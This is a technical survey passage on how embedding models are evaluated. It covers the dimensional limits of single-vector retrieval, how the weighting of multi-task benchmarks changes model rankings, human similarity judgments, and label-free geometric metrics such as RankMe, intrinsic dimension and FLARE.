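Replies from 2026 agree that single-vector encoders do badly on LIMIT but mostly reject too few dimensions as the explanation. The free-vector experiment had already given evidence against this explanation, because it fitted all pairs of the 46 documents in 12 dimensions, while encoders with thousands of dimensions failed on the same pairs.

S and colleagues show that five dimensions are enough to retrieve any two of the 50,000 documents if the gap between scores can be arbitrarily small. They number the documents 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give document j the vector (1, j, j², j³, j⁴). The dot product with a query vector is a polynomial in j of degree four, which can cross zero four times, so it can be positive at any two chosen documents and negative at all the others. The same construction works for sets of any size k with 2k + 1 dimensions, however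 large the collection.

This would be an impractical way to build a search engine. The numbers in the vectors have no meaning, and once the vectors are scaled to length one, the gaps between scores are so small that rounding errors would ruin the ranking. Weller and colleagues' original proof did not require a minimum gap between scores. They added that requirement in a later version, and now acknowledge in the appendix that without it the necessary dimension depends only on k.

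The explanation still fails if a minimum gap is required. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) proves that a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k) is enough to nearly achieve the largest gap possible in any number of dimensions. For a fixed k, making the collection a thousand times larger therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions. The paper also finds that training with the sigmoid loss fits free vectors in far fewer dimensions than the objective Weller and colleagues used. The failure points in their free-vector experiment, and the curve drawn through them, therefore partly reflect the choice of training objective.

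Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval*, show that the gap can be at most about 1/√k for large collections. This undermines some of the larger numbers in Weller and colleagues' example, which assumes a gap of 0.2. For sets of 1,000, the maximum is about 0.03, so no number of dimensions could achieve the assumed gap, and the bound of 3,296 can't be used to choose a vector's length.

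In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on stored vectors from real encoders. They froze the document vectors and, for each query, used the correct answers to search for the best possible query vector. The vectors they found had a recall above 95% on nearly all of 20 datasets, while the encoders' own query vectors rarely exceeded 50%.

That ceiling on recall would be high even for random document vectors, provided they had hundreds of dimensions and the sets of answers were small, because adding two documents' vectors together usually gives a query that retrieves both. The test shows that query vectors exist that would retrieve the right documents, but not that the documents are arranged by meaning or that any encoder could find those vectors from the words of the query.

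### What training can fix

If the dimensions aren't the obstacle, better training might help. Weller and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder on examples similar to LIMIT's but with different likes. Recall at 10 reached only 2.8%, so they concluded that unfamiliar material was not the problem. S and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 encoder on some of LIMIT's queries and tested it on the rest. Recall at 10 rose from about 1% to 40%, and they concluded the opposite.

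Part of that gain may come from a shortcut. The training and test queries have their answers in the same 46 documents, and the fine-tuned encoder's recall at 50 was 100%. An encoder could achieve this by learning to rank those 46 documents ahead of all others. Even if it ordered the 46 randomly, its recall at 10 would be 22%. Wikum and colleagues found something similar with a larger Qwen3 encoder. It learned the training queries perfectly, but its recall on new ones was 6.8%, when picking two of the 46 documents at random would give 4.3%. The shortcut probably doesn't explain all of the gain, though. When S and colleagues trained on queries that named two likes instead of one, recall at 10 on LIMIT reached 57%, while recall at 50 stayed at 86%.

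Fine-tuning on LIMIT also made the small Qwen3 encoder worse at MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches, where its recall at 100 fell from 63% to 38%. GTE-ModernColBERT's recall fell only from 83% to 82%, and it solved LIMIT completely. Adjusting a single-vector space to fit one notion of relevance seems to have made it worse for another.

Wikum and colleagues suggest that good query encoders may sometimes be hard to learn. They construct a task that a small network could solve perfectly but a broad class of learning methods could not learn in a reasonable time. They acknowledge that the task is contrived and that better training might close some of the gap in their experiments.

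Too few dimensions may still cause some retrieval failures. *The Voronoi Bottleneck* (2026), a study of product search, examined 500 failed retrievals by hand and attributed 40.2% of them to this cause. Its encoder needed only 32 dimensions for the easiest queries but 256 for the hardest, which is good evidence that shortening vectors harms some searches. The 40.2% is harder to accept, because inspecting a failure by hand can't easily show whether the space had too few dimensions to return the right answer or the encoder put the query in the wrong place.

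Single-vector embeddings have limits on some tasks. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a family of retrieval tasks for which the number of dimensions a single vector needs grows exponentially with the size of the task, while multi-vector models avoid this growth. Such proofs matter because multi-vector models also store more numbers per document, and earlier work had left open whether one long vector of the same total size could do as well, as *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) points out.

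Practical results also favour several vectors. On the small version of LIMIT, *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports a recall at 2 of 91.4% for a new multi-vector model, well above Promptriever's 54.3%. Single-vector encoders may contain more of the necessary information than their scores suggest. *Latent Terms* (2026) extracts keyword-like features from these encoders' internal representations and ranks documents by those features with BM25. The paper attributes the limit to the scoring mechanism, which compares only one vector with another.

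## Does a collection of tasks escape the limits of a taxonomy?

With a large collection of tasks, nobody has to choose one correct way of grouping things. But many of the tasks have their own label lists, and the overall score depends on which tasks someone included and how much each one counts.

### The case for many tasks

A collection of tasks can test each of Clevr-4's four groupings and score it separately, and those scores stay valid when someone adds a fifth task.

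Task scores are also closer to practical use. A museum that wants to search its photographs by typed description learns more from testing an embedding on that kind of search than from measuring its agreement with WordNet.

MIEB, the image benchmark by Xiao and colleagues, shows how a new task can reveal something that no list of objects covers. In its "visual STS" tasks, the evaluator takes pairs of sentences that people have rated for similarity, turns each sentence into an image of its text, and compares the similarity of the images' embeddings with the ratings. The results showed that encoders such as CLIP can read to some extent, which had gone largely unnoticed. The encoders' scores also had a correlation of over 99% with how well multimodal language models built on them did at tasks that involve reading text in images.

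### From word embeddings to MTEB

The argument for many tasks began with word embeddings. Schnabel, Labutov and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluation methods for unsupervised word embeddings*, compared six embeddings and found that their ranking depended on the test. CBOW, a version of word2vec, came first on 10 of 14 datasets of word similarities, analogies and the like, and also at classifying film reviews. C&W, an older embedding, averaged 43.0 on the 14 datasets, against CBOW's 58.6, but it came first at finding the noun phrases in a sentence. It scored 94.12 there against CBOW's 93.93, a small but statistically significant difference. The researchers advised against using any downstream task as a proxy for general quality.

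*Evaluating Word Embeddings Using a Representative Suite of Practical Tasks* (Nayak, Angeli and Manning, 2016) treats the same finding as a reason to use several tasks together. Its suite, VecEval, has two tasks that depend on grammar and four that depend more on meaning, such as recognizing names and classifying questions.

VecEval doesn't average the raw scores. It measures how far an embedding reduces the errors of a simple baseline:

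relative error reduction = (score − baseline)/(100 − baseline)

Raising accuracy from 96% to 97% removes a quarter of the errors, while raising it from 80% to 81% removes only a twentieth. A plain average counts the two gains equally. Adjusting for this seems reasonable, but it also gives tiny gains on nearly solved tasks a lot of influence.

SentEval, the collection on which Wieting and Kiela tested their random encoders, did something similar for sentence embeddings. *MTEB* (2022) then brought together eight types of text task, tested over 30 models and found that none was best at everything. Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *MMTEB*, expanded it through an open collaboration to more than 500 tasks in over 250 languages, and selected smaller benchmarks from that pool. MIEB extends the same software to images. These are three of the resulting benchmarks:

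| Benchmark | Inputs | Tasks | Largest task types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTEB (English, version 2) | English text | 41 | 10 retrieval, 9 similarity, 8 classification, 8 clustering |
| MTEB (Multilingual) | Text in over 250 languages | 132 | 43 classification, 18 retrieval, 17 clustering |
| MIEB | Images, with or without text | 130 | 45 retrieval, 23 zero-shot classification, 22 linear probing |

Enevoldsen and colleagues made the selection partly automatic. For the multilingual benchmark, they started with 343 tasks and used linear regression to predict each model's score on one task from its scores on the others. They dropped the most predictable task and repeated this until the predictions for every task they could still drop had a rank correlation below 0.8 with the real scores. They made exceptions to keep languages and task types covered.

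This stops near-duplicate tasks from dominating the average. However, it shows only that tasks are redundant for the models tested so far. A future encoder might do well on one task and badly on another, even if earlier models' scores on the two were always correlated.

The entry check has a similar limit. The researchers ran two encoders on each proposed task and looked more closely if the scores were near chance, near perfect or similar for both. With this check, a distinction that no current encoder captures can be hard to tell from a faulty dataset, although the researchers could still keep a task that was merely hard.

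### Label lists inside the tasks

Every classification task uses categories that somebody fixed before anyone looked at the embedding. In MIEB, 50 of the 130 tasks are linear-probing, zero-shot or clustering tasks, all of which rely on class labels. The linear-probing and zero-shot tasks mostly use the same datasets. One of the datasets is ImageNet, whose classes come from WordNet, so embeddings are still judged partly against WordNet. In the multilingual version of MTEB, 65 of the 132 tasks are classification or clustering.

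With dozens of category lists, a badly drawn category in one of them has little effect on the total score. More lists don't help with a gap that all of them share. If every list includes objects and none includes moods, adding a hundred similar lists won't test whether someone can use the embedding to search for melancholy pictures.

Many retrieval tasks also depend on categories, because they use class labels to decide which results are relevant. Römer and Dickscheid, for example, judged retrieval by the same action labels that they used to train their probes. They describe the retrieval score as a test of whether the embedding space has semantically meaningful neighbourhoods, but it tests only whether the neighbourhoods match those labels. A clip of a different action counts as wrong even if it closely resembles the query in setting or mood.

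A medical example shows how much the rule for relevance can matter. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (Viviers, de Bruin and colleagues, 2026) tested two text encoders for mapping research papers. The test used 57,606 papers that had Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a standard set of index terms for medical literature. Two papers counted as relevant to each other if they shared at least one heading.

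The papers had about 13 headings each, so an average query had more than 50,000 relevant papers. Picking papers at random would therefore be right about 87% of the time. The researchers also counted how many headings each result shared with the query, and used that number as the grade for nDCG. They compared the encoders with TF-IDF, a lexical baseline that weights words by how rare they are:

| System | Relevant papers in the top ten | Headings shared with the query | nDCG for the top ten |
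|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 98.8% | 4.56 | 0.267 |
| TF-IDF | 98.2% | 4.31 | 0.243 |
| BioClinical ModernBERT | 95.3% | 3.44 | 0.126 |

Viviers and colleagues warn that scores on the first measure are close to the maximum, and they rely more on the graded measures. The graded measures separate the systems better, but they still give no credit for a connection that has no MeSH heading. This is a drawback for a project that aims to find unexplored links between fields.

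Other tasks come closer to avoiding a fixed taxonomy because they don't need a list of classes. MTEB's multilingual version has 13 tasks in which the right answer is the translation of a sentence, and 16 that use people's similarity ratings.

### The average depends on how someone sorts the tasks

There are two common ways to combine the scores. The mean by task averages all the scores, while the mean by task type averages the scores within each type and then averages those results. In *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report both means for the English version of MTEB, which has one summarization dataset and ten retrieval datasets. In the mean by task type, the summarization dataset counts as much as all ten retrieval datasets together.

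The choice can reverse a ranking. These are MIEB's scores on its 125 English tasks for Voyage-multimodal-3, a commercial model, and SigLIP-so400m, a CLIP-style encoder. Xiao and colleagues publish the mean by type, and the mean by task follows from their scores and the number of tasks:

| Task type | Tasks | Voyage | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 45 | 38.8 | 40.8 |
| Zero-shot classification | 23 | 58.2 | 70.8 |
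| Linear probing | 22 | 71.3 | 84.6 |
| Document understanding | 10 | 71.1 | 56.4 |
| Visual STS | 7 | 81.8 | 68.0 |
| Matching captions despite near-miss alternatives | 7 | 43.5 | 40.4 |
| Questions about what is visible | 6 | 48.6 | 46.3 |
| Clustering | 5 | 82.4 | 82.1 |
| **Mean by type** | | **62.0** | **61.2** |
| **Mean by task** | | **55.6** | **58.7** |

Voyage is ahead on five of the eight types, but the three on which SigLIP is ahead contain 90 of the 125 tasks.

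A mean by task gives more weight to whatever kinds of dataset are plentiful. A mean by type avoids this but depends on how someone divided the tasks into types, which is itself a small taxonomy. MIEB scores document understanding in the same way as retrieval but lists it separately because of interest in searching documents. If MIEB counted it as retrieval, the mean by type would be 61.5 for Voyage and 62.3 for SigLIP, and SigLIP would move into first place.

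The same thing happens with text. On MMTEB's benchmark for languages of India, GritLM-7B beats e5-mistral-7b when scores are averaged over tasks (60.2 to 60.0) but loses when they are averaged over task types (58.0 to 58.4). More than half of the 23 datasets are classification tasks, and four of the task types have only one dataset each.

Enevoldsen and colleagues rank models by a third method, a voting method called the Borda count. On each task, a model earns more points the higher it ranks. This avoids adding up scores on different scales, but it also ignores how much better one model scores than another. On the Indian languages, an older model called LaBSE has a higher mean than GritLM both by task and by type, but it has fewer Borda points and ranks two places lower.

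### How much do tasks disagree?

The weights given to tasks would hardly matter if every task ranked embeddings in the same order. Bakarov (2018), in *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods*, argues that performance on different downstream tasks doesn't correlate at all, so they can't give a global score. That claim is too strong, because the study Bakarov cites, by Schnabel and colleagues, tested only six embeddings on two downstream tasks.

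*What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance* (Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky, 2018) gives better evidence, from 60 word embeddings, that tasks fall into groups. Scores on word similarity and analogies correlated with each other and with scores on tasks such as classifying reviews and inference between sentences. These scores correlated little with scores on three tasks that label individual words or phrases, such as tagging parts of speech.

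An embedding trained on grammatical relations put "colours", "coloration" and "hue" near "color". FastText, which also uses the spelling of parts of words, tended to put misspellings and compounds such as "barcolor" there instead. Rogers and colleagues argue that it is meaningless to ask which embedding is better without an application in mind.

Recent encoders still rank differently depending on the task. Zhang and colleagues compared ways of training the same 4-billion-parameter model. Mixing all the training datasets gave 87.3 on classification and 55.0 on retrieval. Training a separate model for each type of task and merging them gave 80.5 and 57.2. The mixed version has the higher overall mean, but someone building a search engine might prefer the merged one.

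A model's rank also depends on which languages the tasks cover. GritLM ranks first on MMTEB's European benchmark but fifth on the Indian one, where multilingual-e5-large-instruct, a model less than a tenth of its size, scores 10 points higher. Enevoldsen and colleagues attribute this mainly to pre-training, which was mostly in English for the model behind GritLM and covered about 100 languages for the smaller model.

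Results across tasks therefore agree enough for a broad benchmark to identify generally weak encoders, but the order of the strongest ones often depends on the mix of tasks.

### Judgments without named categories

Researchers can also ask people to compare items without giving them any categories. In an odd-one-out test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the others. The evaluator finds the embedding's odd one out by computing the cosine similarity of each of the three pairs and taking the item outside the most similar pair. For the bat, the owl and the dog, the most similar pair in the toy embedding is the bat and the owl, so the odd one out is the dog. A zoologist might pick the owl instead, because bats and dogs are both mammals.

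In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) used 4.7 million such choices, made by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. They asked whether an embedding becomes more useful when it agrees more closely with people's similarity judgments.

The simplest method fitted a linear map that made the embedding agree with the human choices as often as possible. The resulting embedding was worse for learning new classes from a few examples. The three objects in each test were chosen at random, so people's choices mostly reflected broad categories, such as animals or food. The map rearranged the space to match those categories but disrupted the finer structure. Only 12% of a set of ImageNet pictures had the same nearest neighbour as before.

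A second method added a penalty for disturbing local similarities. It kept the nearest neighbour for 76% of the pictures, matched people's judgements almost as well as the first, and improved few-shot learning. A high odd-one-out score on random objects is therefore weak evidence that an embedding captures fine distinctions.

The follow-up, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, tested broad and fine distinctions separately. It appeared in *Nature* in November 2025, as Google DeepMind (2025) announced. The researchers collected new choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. They then fine-tuned several image encoders on a large set of artificial choices, which came from a model fitted to the earlier human data. The table shows how often the encoders agreed with the majority of people, where guessing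 would give 33%. The last column shows how often one person agreed with the majority of the others:

| What the triplet tests | Original encoders | After fine-tuning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| The boundary between categories | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

The encoders did well at category boundaries, which classification tasks test, but much worse at comparing broadly different things. An encoder trained to name the objects in images scored 36% on the broad triplets, barely better than guessing. To name objects, it has to separate lizards from plants, but it can do that even if the two groups are close together. In its embedding space, lizards were close to some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. A benchmark of only classification tasks could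 easily miss this.

Fine-tuning moved the lizards closer to other animals. It also improved accuracy in 32 of 40 tests in which a probe had only one labelled example per class. So the human choices seem to contain useful information that the original training left out.

As the last column shows, people agreed with the majority only 62% of the time on broad triplets. Many of those questions therefore have no clear right answer, which limits what we can conclude from the scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that judgments may vary between cultures and that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable.

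Schnabel and colleagues used a related test for words. They took a word and its two nearest neighbours, added an intruder from further away, and asked people to spot the intruder. One set was "finally", "eventually", "immediately" and "put". An embedding called TSCCA did at least as well as CBOW on this test, although it did significantly worse when people chose between the neighbours that each embedding suggested. So the ranking of embeddings can depend on what people are asked, even when neither test uses named categories.

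### Can people learn the groups an encoder forms?

Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, took groups of images from the encoder and tested whether people could understand them. They studied SeLa, which sorts images into groups as it learns, and MoCo, whose embeddings they divided into groups with k-means. Both methods learned from ImageNet's images without labels, and each produced 3,000 groups.

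In the learnability test, a participant saw ten pictures from a group and chose which of two new pictures also belonged to it. In the describability test, the participant saw a short written description instead of the ten pictures. Guessing would give 50% accuracy in both tests.

The researchers also measured how closely each group matched ImageNet's labels:

purity = 1 − H/log 1,000

Here H is the entropy of the ImageNet labels in the group, and 1,000 is the number of labels. A group with only one label has a purity of 1. An even mix of 32 labels has a purity of about 0.5, and an even mix of 16 about 0.6. The table gives the results for groups at three levels of purity, with SeLa's score first and MoCo's second. The wrong picture came either from a random other group or, in the harder version, from the most similar one:

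| Purity | Learnable, random wrong picture | Learnable, similar wrong picture | Describable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3–0.4 | 72%, 90% | 55%, 57% | 84%, 78% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 97%, 97% | 72%, 63% | 94%, 97% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 99%, 99% | 72%, 75% | 99%, 99% |

Groups in the middle row match no single ImageNet class, so a score based on ImageNet's labels would penalize them. Yet people recognized their members almost as reliably as those of real ImageNet classes, on which they scored 99%. Some other groups were finer than ImageNet's classes. For example, SeLa separated beach volleyball from indoor volleyball, while ImageNet has only one volleyball class.

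People could usually tell a group's pictures from those of a random other group, but in the harder version they often couldn't tell them from those of its closest neighbour. Even the purest groups scored only 72% and 75%. The methods made three times as many groups as ImageNet has labels, so they probably split some natural categories in arbitrary places. The groups often had a recognizable core, but their exact boundaries may not mean much.

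Descriptions worked better than examples for SeLa's least pure groups (84% against 72%). Some groups shared features that people could easily miss in ten examples but understood at once from a phrase such as "low quality photo". This also shows that a group can be easy to describe even if it has little to do with what its pictures depict.

### A matter of degree

Even these tests depend partly on taxonomies. Participants in the learnability test never needed an ImageNet label, but their pictures came from ImageNet, so its classes had determined most of what they could see. The odd-one-out data started with a list of 1,854 objects, so it can't show whether an encoder captures the weather in a photograph or the relationship between two people.

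A test depends less on a taxonomy when fewer of its decisions are based on a fixed list of categories. Comparing an embedding's distances with those in WordNet uses WordNet both to choose the items and to decide how close they should be. A retrieval task with class labels doesn't use WordNet's distances, but it still relies on a list of classes. Tests that use translation pairs or odd-one-out choices don't need class labels to determine which answers are right, though someone still has to choose the sentences and pictures.

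A test isn't always better for depending less on a fixed list of labels. If a hospital needs to sort scans into five diagnoses, a task with those five labels is the right test, and similarity judgments from the general public would be a poor substitute. Fixed lists are a problem mainly when someone presents the score as a measure of meaning in general.

Collections of tasks make that mistake easier to avoid because they also report separate scores. Someone who wants to search scanned documents can ignore the average and look only at MIEB's document tasks, where Voyage beats SigLIP by almost 15 points. But anyone claiming that one of the two captures more meaning overall has to defend a particular weighting of the scores, since reasonable weightings give different winners.

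## Can an embedding be judged without any labels?

Labelled tasks depend on categories that someone chose, so one might try to judge an embedding by the geometry of its vectors alone. Labels are also often unavailable in practice. A company that plans to search its own contracts or medical records usually has no labelled queries to test an encoder with. A label-free metric needs only a frozen encoder and a collection of unlabelled inputs.

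### Effective rank

Training that pulls matching inputs together can squeeze all the vectors into a few directions, or even into a single point, a failure called collapse. An embedding with 2,000 coordinates that varies in only three directions can't support many distinctions, so it seems sensible to count the directions in use.

The ordinary rank of a matrix does this, but it counts a direction in full however little the vectors extend along it. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, use "effective rank" instead, which gives weak directions less weight. Put the embeddings in a table with one row per input. A standard calculation finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value, σ, which is large if the vectors extend far along it. Dividing each singular value by the sum of them all gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. Then

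RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the shares, which is highest when they are all equal. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each share for numerical stability.) Here are two small examples:

| Singular values | Shares | Entropy | RankMe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 1.386 | 4.00 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.168 | 1.18 |

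The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases.

A high rank should help because a linear probe can separate more groupings when the vectors vary in more independent directions. Garrido and colleagues tested this on 110 image encoders from five training methods, using 11 datasets. Among encoders trained with the same method, those with a higher effective rank generally had higher probe accuracy. They consider a high rank necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and warn against using it to compare different training methods.

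### Intrinsic dimension

Locating a point on a rolled-up sheet of paper takes three coordinates in the room but only two on the sheet, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is 2. Effective rank can't detect this because the roll extends in all three directions of the room.

Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, estimate it from two distances per point: r₁ to the nearest neighbour and r₂ to the second nearest. Suppose the points are spread randomly and evenly at this small scale. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second. In d dimensions, a ball with 1/x of the radius has (1/x)ᵈ of the volume, so the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows the rule

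P(μ > x) = x⁻ᵈ

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first half of the time. In ten dimensions, this happens about once in a thousand. The value of d that makes the observed ratios most likely is

d = N / Σ log μᵢ

where N is the number of points. Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratios instead, and got 2.01 for 2,500 points on a rolled sheet.

The method can fail when the points aren't random. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (*IdEst*, 2026) placed points at even intervals along a helix, which has one dimension. Each point's two nearest neighbours are then almost equally far away, so the ratios of those distances are close to 1 and the estimated dimension grows without limit. Their method instead finds the shortest network of links that joins all the points and measures how the network's total length grows as points are added. On a curve the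 length soon stops growing, while on a surface it grows with the square root of the number of points.

A lower intrinsic dimension is supposed to be better. One theoretical reason is that a bound on a classifier's error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is now the number of training examples and d is the intrinsic dimension. Halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many examples if d is 10, and about a million times as many if d is 20. An embedding can have both a low intrinsic dimension and a high effective rank, since a single curve can wind through many directions.

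### A comparison of 260 vision models

In *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026) compared seven label-free metrics of representation quality on 260 vision encoders, of which 209 were trained with labels, 32 without labels and 19 with both kinds of training. They froze the encoders and fitted a linear classifier by regularized least squares on each of six datasets. They then computed the rank correlation between each metric and the classifier's accuracy, and repeated the analysis with a nearest-neighbour readout.

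The table shows results for three of the metrics. The first two columns of numbers use the linear classifier. For intrinsic dimension, a negative correlation is the desired result.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | RankMe | κ, linear | κ, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | 0.22 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | −0.37 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
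| Flowers-102 (flowers) | −0.76 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

Intrinsic dimension was the best predictor overall. It was the only metric with a significant correlation in the expected direction on all six datasets, and the nearest-neighbour results were similar. But intrinsic dimension was weak on scenes and satellite images, where RankMe did better.

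The metric κ is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. It seemed to predict accuracy well on satellite images, but most of its correlations disappeared with the nearest-neighbour readout. Arputharaj and colleagues conclude that κ seemed to work because of the least-squares solver, whose results depend directly on κ. This is plausible, but a high κ should make the solution less stable, and here it was associated with higher accuracy. Fitting the linear classifier with a different solver would have tested the explanation more directly, because switching to nearest neighbours changes more than the solver.

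The results also differ greatly between architectures, which the overall figures don't show. Among ResNets, intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation with accuracy on four of the six datasets. RankMe correlated with accuracy much more strongly within each family of architectures than across them. On CIFAR-100, its correlation was 0.24 for all the encoders together but between 0.60 and 0.90 within each of the four families. RankMe's correlation within a family was significant in 23 of the 24 combinations of family and dataset.

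I suspect much of this comes from size. Larger networks in a family often have longer vectors, which allow a higher effective rank, and they are often more accurate too. When the researchers divided RankMe by the number of coordinates, only one of the 24 correlations was still significantly positive, and eight were significantly negative. Intrinsic dimension, however, remained a significant predictor on every dataset except Places-365 after they corrected for the number of weights in each network.

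The training objective also affected how closely such metrics tracked accuracy. The Self-Cluster metric measures how bunched the vectors are compared with an even spread over a sphere. On Food-101, its correlation with accuracy was −0.91 for encoders trained without labels and −0.12 for those trained with them. Training without labels often pushes vectors apart to prevent collapse, which ordinary training with labels doesn't aim to do. For intrinsic dimension, the correlations on the same dataset were −0.73 and −0.23. Mordacq and colleagues likewise found correlations of about −0.8 on four datasets for 33 encoders, nearly all trained without class labels. CLIP and similar models fitted the pattern least well.

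### Predicting one embedding from another

Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE*, take a different approach to text encoders. They measure how much one encoder's embeddings reveal about other encoders' embeddings of the same texts. To score encoder A:

1. Embed an unlabelled collection with all the candidate encoders.
2. Choose another encoder, B, and train a density model on its vectors. The model estimates how probable each vector is, which gives the average uncertainty about B's vectors, H(V).
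3. Train a second density model that also receives A's vector for the same text. This gives the uncertainty that remains, H(V | U).
4. Subtract the second number from the first and divide by the number of coordinates in B's vectors.
5. Repeat with every other encoder in the role of B, and take the median.

The density model is a normalizing flow, a network of reversible steps that turns a complicated distribution of vectors into a bell-shaped one. Because the steps are reversible, the model can calculate the probability density of the original vectors exactly. *When is an Embedding Model More Promising than Another?* (2024) used a simpler density model in an earlier version of the idea, but Jiang and colleagues found that model unreliable for vectors with thousands of coordinates.

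FLARE was tested with eight encoders on 11 datasets, all released after the encoders' training data ended. Labels were used only to check the resulting rankings. The rank correlation with the labelled results reached 0.90 on one dataset, fell to 0.43 on three others and averaged 0.70. None of the four older metrics tested averaged above 0.08.

With only eight encoders, these figures are easy to overrate. Six of the encoders are large, with at least 3,584 coordinates, and two are much smaller. If the two small ones really are the worst on some dataset, a metric that put them last and ordered the other six at random would have an average correlation of 0.57 and order 71% of pairs correctly. FLARE ordered 73.1% of pairs correctly. It did better at the top of the ranking, where its first three encoders included at least two of the true top three on 10 of the 11 datasets. Choosing three of the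 six large encoders at random would achieve this only half of the time. So FLARE probably detects more than size, but its average correlation of 0.70 overstates how well it distinguishes between encoders.

The score also depends on which other encoders are in the pool, as noted in the 2024 paper about its own version. Four of the eight encoders here are built on the same language model, Mistral-7B. An embedding gets no credit for encoding a distinction that none of the others encodes.

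### Variation without meaning

The main objection to label-free metrics is that they count variation whether or not it means anything. RankMe for the six animals' two-number embeddings is 1.80, out of a possible 2. Adding a third coordinate for the first letter of each animal's English name, from 1/26 for A to 1 for Z, raises RankMe to 2.55, although the letter has nothing to do with how the animal lives. Multiplying the flight values in the original embeddings by ten loses no information, but it lowers RankMe from 1.80 to 1.27.

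*LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point in general terms. A linear map can change an embedding's singular values arbitrarily, and even a random mapping can have a high effective rank. The paper also reports the problem in practice with I-JEPA, which trains an encoder to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image. The rank rose sharply early in training and then fell, and accuracy was best far from the peak.

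One solution is to embed several altered versions of each image and give less weight to directions in which those versions differ. On I-JEPA, this raised the rank correlation with probe accuracy from 0.58 to 0.82 (by Kendall's measure, which compares the order of pairs). But somebody has to choose the alterations. If they include colour changes, the metric treats colour as noise, so it would be a poor choice for anyone who wants to search by colour.

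In text, passage length is one source of irrelevant variation. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) found that length largely determined many geometric metrics, although effective rank was among the least affected. After a correction for length, none of the metrics worked as a general measure of text quality. FLARE could have a related problem, because if every encoder in the pool encodes passage length, an embedding gets credit for encoding it too.

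### The labels return in the validation

Researchers judge label-free metrics such as RankMe, intrinsic dimension and FLARE by comparing their scores with results on labelled tasks. If an embedding captured distinctions that no test dataset had labels for, a high score from one of these metrics would appear to be wrong. These comparisons therefore can't show that a metric detects meaning that the labelled tasks miss.

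The choice of labelled tasks also affects which metric looks best. Intrinsic dimension came first in a comparison where four of the six datasets were about recognizing objects, including dishes and flowers. RankMe might have come first if more of the datasets had been about scenes and satellite images.

This circularity is less of a problem for someone who only wants an easy way to predict task performance. They can check a metric against performance on tasks that have labels, then use it on tasks without them, provided the correlation carries over.

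### Detecting collapse and shortlisting models

Label-free metrics are most convincing when the candidates come from the same training method and differ a lot in quality. Garrido and colleagues used one such metric, RankMe, to choose training settings, and the resulting encoders were on average less than half a percentage point worse on ImageNet than those chosen with labels.

The best metric still depends on the training method. Mordacq and colleagues trained encoders with many different settings and used each metric to select one. With VICReg, a method designed to keep the vectors spread out, accuracy ranged from 37.5% to 69.1%. Selecting by RankMe gave the best encoder, while selecting by their own metric gave one at 65.5%. With I-JEPA, accuracy ranged from 49.0% to 66.5%, and the encoder selected by RankMe scored 61.9%, compared with 66.4% for the one selected by their metric. All four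 selected encoders were well above the bottom of their range.

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small language models and studied mainly the matrix that converts a model's internal vectors into scores for the next word. The matrix's effective rank depended heavily on training settings such as batch size, and none of the geometric metrics they tried reliably predicted performance. They recommend using these metrics alongside ordinary tasks to diagnose training, and comparing them only between models trained under matching conditions.

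Shortlisting can save a lot of computing. In *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance*, Whetten, Maison and colleagues (2025) trained 30 speech encoders and measured effective rank a quarter of the way through. The rank at that point had a correlation of −0.90 with the final error rate at transcribing English speech similar to the training data. They estimate that training all 30 for twice as long as they did would take about 16,800 GPU hours. Stopping all but the best five at the point where they measured the rank would cut this to about 4,550.

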